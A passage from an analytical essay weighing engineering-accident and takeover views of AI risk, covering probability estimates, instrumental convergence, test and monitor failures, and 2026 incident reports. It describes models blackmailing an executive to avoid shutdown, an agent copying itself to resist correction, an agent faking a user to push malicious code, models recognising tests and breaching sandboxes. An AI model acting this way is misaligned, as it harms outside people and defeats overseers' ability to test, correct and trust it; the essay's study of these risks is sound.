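Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. The second premise might fail if companies can do most valuable work with collections of specialised tools that don't plan. He gave the third premise a probability of only 40 percent because an agent only has to be safe in the situations it will meet, and developers can limit those. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment.

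The fourth premise describes something worse than Chernobyl, which cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars by the figure Carlsmith uses. He thought it more likely than not that people would contain a problem of that size, so he put the fifth premise at 40 percent. He considered the sixth highly likely but not certain, because the AI systems that took over might create a good future.

Changing one premise changes the total in proportion. A reader in 2026 who thinks that such agents are now certain to become possible can raise the first premise to 100 percent, which makes the total 7.9 percent. Someone who thinks alignment will probably be very hard might double the third premise to 80 percent, which makes the total 10.3 percent. An optimist who puts the same premise at 10 percent gets 1.3 percent. Even raising one of the 40 percent premises to 100 percent multiplies the total by only two and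 a half, so no single change can lift it above 13 percent. A reader would have to disagree with Carlsmith on several premises to reach a much higher estimate. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, his results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he did not update the six original numbers.

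Some critics think this method produces estimates that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as more independent than they are. Suppose two premises depend entirely on the same unknown fact, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. The chance that both hold is also 50 percent, but someone who gives each premise 50 percent and multiplies gets 25 percent. With six such premises, multiplying gives 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises probably overlap in this way, because a world that has let AI agents do a trillion dollars of damage may be bad at stopping them.

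People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. But an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and said he would add a percentage point or two for this.

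He also had reasons to think his estimate might be too high. The story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and most such stories about the future turn out wrong. The friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI were also far more worried about it than most people. No one can calculate the combined effect of these biases, so the 5 percent total deserves little weight. The separate premises are more useful because they show where people disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect audits, monitoring and restricted access to keep AI under control, which is mostly an argument against the third and fifth premises.

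### Instrumental convergence and its critics

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, would be useful for many different goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A robot that recognises this has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death. By the same reasoning, it would be more likely to succeed if it had a spare battery and nobody could change its goal.

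A counting argument extends this to agents whose goals nobody knows. An agent might be able either to accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or to stay on and choose among nine others. An observer who knows nothing about its goals has no reason to expect it to prefer any one of the ten outcomes over the others. The chance that it prefers shutdown is then one in ten, or one in a hundred if there are 99 other outcomes. In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a related, more general theorem.

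Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that this kind of reasoning supports a much weaker claim than the X-risk camp needs. He separates three versions of the thesis:

- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

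Each version is harder to establish than the one before. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want money want to rule the world. Similarly, proponents of the argument have to show both that power would be useful to an AI and that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would seek power even if humanity lost its future as a result.

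Thorstad objects to the counting argument by supposing that engineers replace the single "off" outcome with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are still nine outcomes outside it, the same counting implies that the agent's favourite is ten times as likely to be inside Dreamland as outside it. Either the danger is very easy to fix, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, and he seems to be right. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that did not make him likely to become a mugger, because his upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes an AI's.

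But Dreamland doesn't help with the coffee robot. The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown because its actual goal is to fetch coffee, and it couldn't do that in Dreamland either. The question is then whether it also has other values that would stop it from hurting someone to stay on.

Thorstad thinks that modern language models probably do. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, how it would cure cancer as fast as possible if it were superintelligent and had no other aim. It suggested sensible strategies, and refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is fair evidence that a modern system can understand an instruction without taking it to a harmful extreme. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power because, as MIRI objects, an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values being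 tested.

Tarsney had already replied in June 2025 to an earlier draft of Thorstad's paper and to similar criticism by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position gives an agent every option another does and more, no agent does worse by choosing it and many do better, so to that extent power is useful for nearly any goal.

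Tarsney also proved that this often fails to predict what an agent will do. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that would be content with any outcome but one should choose the first position, where it can avoid the bad outcome entirely. An agent that wants only one of the four should choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half rather than a third. Neither position offers more power in general, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict its choice.

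The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome doesn't have to give up one kind of power for another, so nearly every agent would find that position attractive unless it was already content or the downsides of trying were too great. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

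This weakens Thorstad's comparison with human beings. Most people don't try to take over the world, but hardly any of them could, so their restraint is poor evidence of what they would do with the chance. Thorstad answers that most normal people wouldn't want to rule the world anyway. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that alignment will be hard, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. But he notes that even a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. On the evidence of both papers, instrumental convergence makes the X-risk argument plausible but isn't enough to establish it, because the argument depends mostly on what training does to an agent's values.

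### From one in ten to near-certainty

MIRI thinks training will almost certainly fail. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like today's methods.

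For six premises to multiply to 90 percent, their probabilities would have to average about 98 percent. The comparison is rough because MIRI is predicting extinction and doesn't set a date of 2070, but it shows how different its view is from Carlsmith's. Carlsmith sees several points at which things might go right, while MIRI thinks many routes lead to the same default outcome. An AI could have other uses for the air, water, sunlight and land that humans need, and humans could build a rival AI, so it would have a reason to remove them even if they were no direct threat.

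MIRI also thinks that people would have almost no chance of winning a conflict. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than anyone else. They would do about two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI admits that experiments would still take time, but it expects such minds to find ways to need fewer of them. It also doesn't expect trade to protect humans. In economics, a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one even if it is better at everything, but MIRI replies that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars.

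Much of this is persuasive if a superintelligence already has the wrong goals. MIRI and Carlsmith differ most on the earlier claim that its goals will be wrong. Carlsmith thought developers might be able to remove most of the tendency to seek power by strongly selecting against it in training. MIRI thinks such training could teach a system to hide the tendency, and compares the result to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer but doesn't care whether the trainer lives. Nobody has tested either prediction on a superintelligence, and neither argument justifies a figure as extreme as 90 percent.

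Other people who take the danger seriously give lower figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

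These figures measure different things. Some cover any future that goes very badly, which needn't involve extinction, and some have no deadline. They also aren't very stable. MIRI quotes Hinton suggesting 10 percent over 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, then saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. But people who are less confident than MIRI can still share its alarm. As Axios points out, hardly anyone would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from an aircraft.

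### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He called this his most important sentence. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. That September, he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

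Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they didn't, he said, humans would no longer govern themselves. If development continued at full speed, he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip".

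A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

Christiano expects trouble because a system can score well without really helping. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his and Hinton's view that RLHF rewards a system for answers that people rate highly, which isn't the same as teaching it to want what they want. As systems improve, they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it posted malicious code online, then used a fake second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. In Thorstad's terms,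 the agent pursued a goal unscrupulously, but this was nothing close to the catastrophic version of goal pursuit.

Christiano relies on the speed of recent progress, rather than on gaming the grading, to explain why the danger should arrive within three years. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano told Patel his view had changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. His estimate could be wrong if progress slows, or if very capable systems turn out to be easier to align than he expects. He isn't optimistic about the second possibility. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

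Christiano also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". The word "accident" fits the Chernobylists' concerns better than the event he was describing, in which the AI systems would act deliberately. That event would be an accident only in the sense that the people who built the systems didn't intend it.

### Why test, fail and fix might stop working

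Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and fixing the cause. The X-risk camp doubts that this will work on a capable agent that acts to avoid correction. The first reason is that test results may be less reliable than they seem.

A machine with a random fault that appears once in a hundred uses has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing a thousand independent tests, so a perfect record is excellent evidence that a machine has no such fault. But an agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test will also pass all thousand, and its record is no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

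Testing can still be useful. By the same arithmetic, it would almost certainly catch an agent that failed to recognise one test in a hundred and misbehaved each time. The argument applies only to an agent that recognises nearly every test or, more realistically, behaves well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. MIRI compares ordinary testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in a later lecture that systems can already notice tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

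Repairs may also mislead developers. Replacing a faulty valve removes the fault, but training an AI system out of an observed bad behaviour may either remove the cause or only teach the system to avoid behaviour that developers can see. Both results look like success from the outside. A capable enough system may also interfere with the repair. The trading agent did this by copying itself to other servers, so its owners could no longer correct it by changing the copy they had.

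MIRI calls its last reason the "first critical try". A weak system can't take over, so tests on weak systems never include the situation that matters most, in which an agent could seize control and knows it. Engineers also get only one try with a spacecraft, but after the Mars Polar Lander crashed, NASA could find the mistake and build another lander. If the first failure of a superintelligence is a successful takeover, nobody will be able to correct the design.

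Carlsmith thinks the usual cycle may work for longer than this. He can imagine AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and people containing each incident. Such warning shots could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans on some systems, just as high-profile nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power.

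He also thinks the process could fail. AI capabilities might grow too quickly for people to learn from each incident, especially once AI systems do much of the research. A safer design might cost more or work less well, causing careful companies to fall behind careless ones. And a misaligned agent might behave well for years after deployment because openly trying to gain power isn't yet worth the risk.

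Whether a failure is irreversible therefore depends on the capability of the first agent to make a serious attempt. If people can still stop that agent, they can study what it did, as the police might after catching the trading agent. But a more capable agent can better judge its chances, and an agent that expects to lose has good reason to wait.

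## Does advanced AI fail like a machine or act like an agent?

An agent that waits for a good moment to seize control needs a stable goal, a usable model of the world and some ability to predict the effects of its actions. Chernobylists and the X-risk camp first disagree about whether AI systems have these abilities or soon will. If AI systems lack them, people can treat AI much as they treat reactors and aircraft, but otherwise ordinary engineering may not be enough.

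### What language models lacked in 2023

In her April 2023 essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*, the writer Sarah Constantin accepted that AI with real agency was possible and that giving it safe goals would be hard. But she thought such AI was probably more than ten years away, because language models lacked three things that agency requires.

One was a world model, an internal representation of how things are rather than of which words tend to follow which. Another was causal reasoning. An agent has to predict what its actions will cause, but a system that only reads text sees which things occur together. It might learn that umbrellas accompany rain without learning that opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

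The last was a goal that survives a change in how the system understands the world. Suppose an agent is assigned to protect a bank's money and has learned to recognise money as notes in a vault. When it discovers that most money exists as entries in a database, it may go on guarding the vault, or it may have no usable goal. Constantin compared this to a chess engine that was trained on one notation for positions and generally can't play from another.

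Readers replied that engineers can connect a chess engine to a program that recognises pictures of the board, and that AI could learn cause and effect by practising in video games. One reader argued that a language model might already be capable of agency and only need the right prompt to show it. This is circular, because a model without agency would try and fail to answer a prompt that required it. A better objection was that anyone who thinks alignment is very hard should worry even if dangerous AI is a long way off.

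In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin later withdrew her essay "as it's written". She now expected the industry to eventually build minds as intelligent as people's. Investors' behaviour did much to change her view. She had assumed that nobody would fund expensive projects such as AI-trained robots, but then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million. She still doubted that the models of the time had agency, and she thought a system might need to be aware of its own existence before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources.

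Her claim about world models has held up least well. The blog The Deep Dish shares her scepticism about agency and quotes her essay with approval, but by 2025 it had accepted that language models had learned rules for solving problems that never appeared in their training data.

The claim about causal reasoning has not held up much better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that during 2025, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became able to complete software tasks that take hours. A coding agent changes a program, runs it, sees what breaks and tries again, so it learns from the effects of its actions. Constantin may still be right about the physical world. She doesn't expect AI to invent drugs or hardware without laboratory experiments, and success in software, where a failed attempt takes almost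 no time or money, is weak evidence against her.

Her claim about goals is harder to judge. Agents in 2026 can pursue an assigned goal for hours and look for another route when one is blocked. Yudkowsky and his co-authors also repeat Dwarkesh Patel's account of groups of OpenAI agents that, over the summer of 2026, worked together to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. That is close to the behaviour Constantin thought might require self-awareness. But the agents were trying to score well on tasks that people had set, and the account doesn't show an agent keeping a goal after a deep change in how it understands the world.

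The Deep Dish makes the more basic objection that nothing is at stake for a language model. A living thing has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within certain limits or die. A model's mistakes don't threaten its existence, so on this view it can't want anything and will never act of its own accord. This may be a good account of life, but it is a poor reason to feel safe, because a system with nothing at stake can still pursue a goal, as the chess engine Stockfish does when it plays to win. The Deep Dish also concluded that language models could not turn their predictions into action in the world, but coding agents now do this routinely.

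### Could useful AI stay a tool?

If agency is optional, developers could leave it out. Holden Karnofsky, who later helped run Open Philanthropy, suggested this in 2011, using Google Maps as his model. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it and leaves the choice to a person. Google Maps isn't designed to get drivers to take a particular route, so tricking them would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work the same way and be far safer than an agent.

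The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools anyway, the first of which is economic. Suppose a trading program takes one second to propose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Even if the program became instantaneous, the pair would work only twice as fast. A rival who removes the person has no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as a team, and the human was at first an advantage. By Gwern's account, the programs were so good from about 2007 that teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

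Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which chemical to test next will learn more from a hundred experiments than one that has to learn from whatever results it receives. He adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only giving advice, so it should never do worse than one if it can learn when not to act.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two, because a system could choose which data to learn from without making plans about the world. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes two kinds of "goal-directed" system. Companies will pay for a system that reliably finishes a job, but the X-risk case depends on a system that does whatever best serves some fixed aim, with no limit on how much control it seeks. Building the first kind might not lead to the second.

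Gwern's economic argument also supports the Chernobylists. One of his examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of an ordinary software fault. The software had no aims of its own, but the losses mounted before anyone could step in, because a firm in that business cannot stay competitive if people have to approve each trade.

In his 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could become superhuman in every area without any single system being a general agent. One service might translate, another might design drugs and a third might write software, each with a defined task and a limited budget. Some services would develop better services, so progress could be very fast even though no service had a long-term goal. Drexler did not dismiss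 the dangers of agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

That post itself raises the objection that if someone can assemble a well-behaved agent from safe components, someone else can use the same methods to assemble a badly behaved one. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a problem with the tool itself. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve something, that plan will use the most effective resource the tool's owner has, which may well be the AI acting as an agent.

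Commercial practice has mostly proved Gwern right about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them, and that training a system to be more effective makes it more driven, whatever its developers intended. An early example was OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to repair a broken test.

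Drexler was partly right about the form these products would take. A coding agent usually has a defined job, works on it for a while and stops. But this protects people only if the jobs stay separate, and in 2026 some didn't. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to solve their tasks together, and impersonated one of its administrators.

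### Consistent errors and a "hot mess"

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure whether AI fails like a faulty machine or like an agent with the wrong goal. They reasoned that a model pursuing a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model that is a "hot mess" should make mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

Suppose that two systems recommend doses of a drug and the right dose is 100 milligrams. The first always recommends 105. The second is right on average, but its recommendations scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 5. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which gives 25 for both systems. That total has two parts:

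mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. The first system's error is all bias (5² + 0 = 25) and the second's is all variance (0 + 5² = 25). A system that was 3 milligrams too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4, would have the same total error, with 9 from bias and 16 from variance.

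The two faults need different remedies. Averaging 25 independent recommendations from the second system reduces the variance from 25 to 1, so the average is typically off by only 1 milligram, but averaging 25 recommendations from the first system still gives 105 milligrams.

Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first system, 1 for the second and 0.64 for the mixed one. They measured it for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, adapting the formula to each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question.

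The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, those that ran longer than the median were also considerably more incoherent, although about as accurate.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. These data were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

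Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is good evidence for the Chernobylists' side. A takeover would presumably take many steps, and a plan that becomes less coherent with each step should fail. Models could reduce the problem by checking their work, and averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini did reduce its variance as expected. But actions such as disconnecting a power line can't be averaged in this way.

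The result is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if error from bias fell from 15 to 1 between an old model and a new one, and error from variance fell from 10 to 3, incoherence would rise from 40 to 75 percent. The models tested are also from 2025, several generations behind the agents of late 2026.

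Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. All their tasks had a clear right answer, and they don't believe the training rewards were badly specified for any of them. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Rewarding the wrong thing is the outer alignment failure that the X-risk camp fears, so the experiments leave out one of the two main ways a system could acquire a wrong goal.

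The comparison with industrial accidents is also loose. The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods and the sepsis tool's reliance on doctors' prescriptions both count as biases, because they were consistent rather than random. Consistent error therefore doesn't imply an agent with a goal. A Chernobylist worried about common-cause failure should fear bias more than variance, because every copy of a model has the same bias.

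### Misbehaviour with a purpose

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on the other side, and the two papers share an author, Ethan Perez. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In the main test, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

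Nobody had told the models to resist replacement or blackmail anyone. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's. This looks much more like instrumental convergence than a random fault, because a hot mess would not choose the same unusual action 96 times in 100.

The 96 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an office assistant will blackmail someone, because the setting was very artificial. The researchers had given the model both the secret and the threat, and left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. A language model's training data includes many thrillers, so it may have been completing an obvious plot. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

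Supporters of such tests reply that engineers crash cars on purpose to see rare failures before they happen on the road. An agent that is only playing a villain can also still send a real email, so its motive may matter less than it seems. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a fiction, although what a model says may not reliably reflect what it believes.

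In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) cited the experiment as an example of "some issues" but still thought most current models were pretty well aligned. He was very worried about later models.

The incidents of 2026 answer part of the criticism, because they affected real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting outside people and organisations. One of those runs produced the fake user that Christiano described in Toronto.

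These runs also reveal a problem with using variance to recognise a hot mess. Suppose each run scores 1 if the model overstepped and 0 if it didn't, so the right answer is always 0. The average score is 9/43, or about 0.21, which makes bias² about 0.04 and variance about 0.17:

variance's share = 0.17 ÷ (0.04 + 0.17) ≈ 0.8, or about 80 percent

By this measure, Mythos 5 was mostly a hot mess. Yet in the run with the fake user, it took a series of steps that made sense only as a plan. The measure compares runs with each other, but the X-risk argument depends on whether an agent is coherent within a single run. For example, a model that carried out a careful plan in one run out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 99 percent.

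A second group of incidents fits both readings more easily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were on the open internet. To a Chernobylist, this is a normal accident, in which a configuration error let the models reach real systems and they acted before anyone noticed. An X-risk reader will notice that the models could break in and kept going. But the instructions gave Claude a false description of its situation, so the break-ins are weak evidence about whether it would knowingly attack a real target.

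Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access, and a second found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests such events are rare, though an earlier search had missed one of the four. Claude did the review in the second scan, so it may have the same blind spots as the system it was checking.

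Moody objects to calling any of these agents "rogue", which he considers an unhelpful anthropomorphism. He has a point, because the word suggests rebellion, and the agents in these incidents were mostly trying too hard to finish their tasks. But their behavior still differed from a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve, since one agent invented a second person to vouch for it.

It is less clear whether newer models are improving. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer ones behaved better. The two organisations disagree about the reason. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognising tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees the same problem with the scores that companies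 publish, since training may have taught the models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, who had once hoped that AI would work like Google Maps, co-wrote the report.

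By the following August, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July, bases that rating on several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything they do is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from narrower misalignment. The report acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

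METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

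Both camps could accept this verdict. Chernobylists would see the models as too unreliable to carry out a takeover, while the X-risk camp would see them as agents that may have the wrong goals but can't yet succeed. Their predictions differ for more capable models, and a model that is safe only because it isn't capable enough will stop being safe as it improves. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that automates AI research. It also concluded that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

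## Would accidents give enough warning?

If METR is right that the models of July 2026 were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to do worse, people have to learn how such systems go wrong before models become capable enough. The two camps also disagree about whether accidents will teach them this in time. Chernobylists expect AI to fail often and visibly, starting with small failures, so that engineers can fix what each one reveals. The X-risk camp thinks the failure that matters most may come without smaller failures of the same kind before it.

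The two camps disagree about warning shots, which are harmful but survivable AI events that alert people to a greater danger. A warning shot is useful only if it comes early enough for people to understand it and act on it.

### The case for optimism

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the chance that advanced AI would turn out safe at about 90 percent, even without extra effort from people who specialise in humanity's long-term future. He argued that developers would see the problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers. His argument depends on gradual progress, because if AI went from feeble to unstoppable in one step, developers would have no weaker system to learn from.

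Shah didn't think a warning had to be as bad as Chernobyl. He imagined a care robot that falsely reports that all its patients are healthy. After a patient dies, investigators discover the false reports. Only one person has died, but every developer has now seen a machine deceive its owners to avoid being switched off.

One reader of the interview worried less about an AI Chernobyl than about never having one to serve as a warning. Chernobyl frightened people into action because radiation is invisible, its effects on the body are horrible and the accident was very expensive. The reader suspected that any AI system able to cause that much fear would be close to one that nobody could control. The reader expected lesser accidents to change little, and thought developers might build an uncontrollable system before a frightening accident happened.

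Shah offered self-driving cars as a field where obvious danger makes people careful. The reader replied that careful engineers don't program a car to delay evasive action after it detects an imminent collision. Uber's test software did something similar, delaying emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The reader also mentioned the health-care model that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Shah hadn't heard of it, although it had been in the news. He then said he mainly expected researchers to change their minds if an AI knowingly did something its developers didn't want, at a time when they already believed AGI was near.

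Other readers expected patches rather than solutions, and gave image generators as an example. Researchers used to score these by how well they captured the whole range of their training pictures. When a new kind of generator produced far more convincing images but left out entire categories, much of the field changed how it scored them. Shah thought this was reasonable if people mostly want good-looking pictures, but he expected people to behave differently if they had compelling evidence that a flaw would kill everyone.

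The best objection was a comparison with fossil fuel companies, which have spent decades playing down the evidence of climate change. Shah answered that an energy executive can expect to escape the worst effects of a warmer climate, but an AI executive couldn't escape human extinction. He admitted that he had become less optimistic about competition between developers after talking to people who study it.

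The events of 2026 suggest he was right to worry. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports that, according to Stuart Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they wanted to stop but would do so only if everyone else did. Their personal stake in survival isn't enough to make them stop, because a company that stops alone loses its investors without making the others any safer. Russell also describes a hard-to-see point of no return, when the time left until AI escapes human control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. Most of the people he talks to think the world has already passed it. If so, warning shots could come before the disaster and still be too late to prevent it.

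### What Chernobyl changed, and the price

Soviet engineers made repairs after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl that they had not made after warnings at Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983. According to the World Nuclear Association, they changed the control rods, added neutron absorbers to the cores of the remaining reactors of the same type, used more highly enriched fuel to compensate, and made the emergency shutdown faster.

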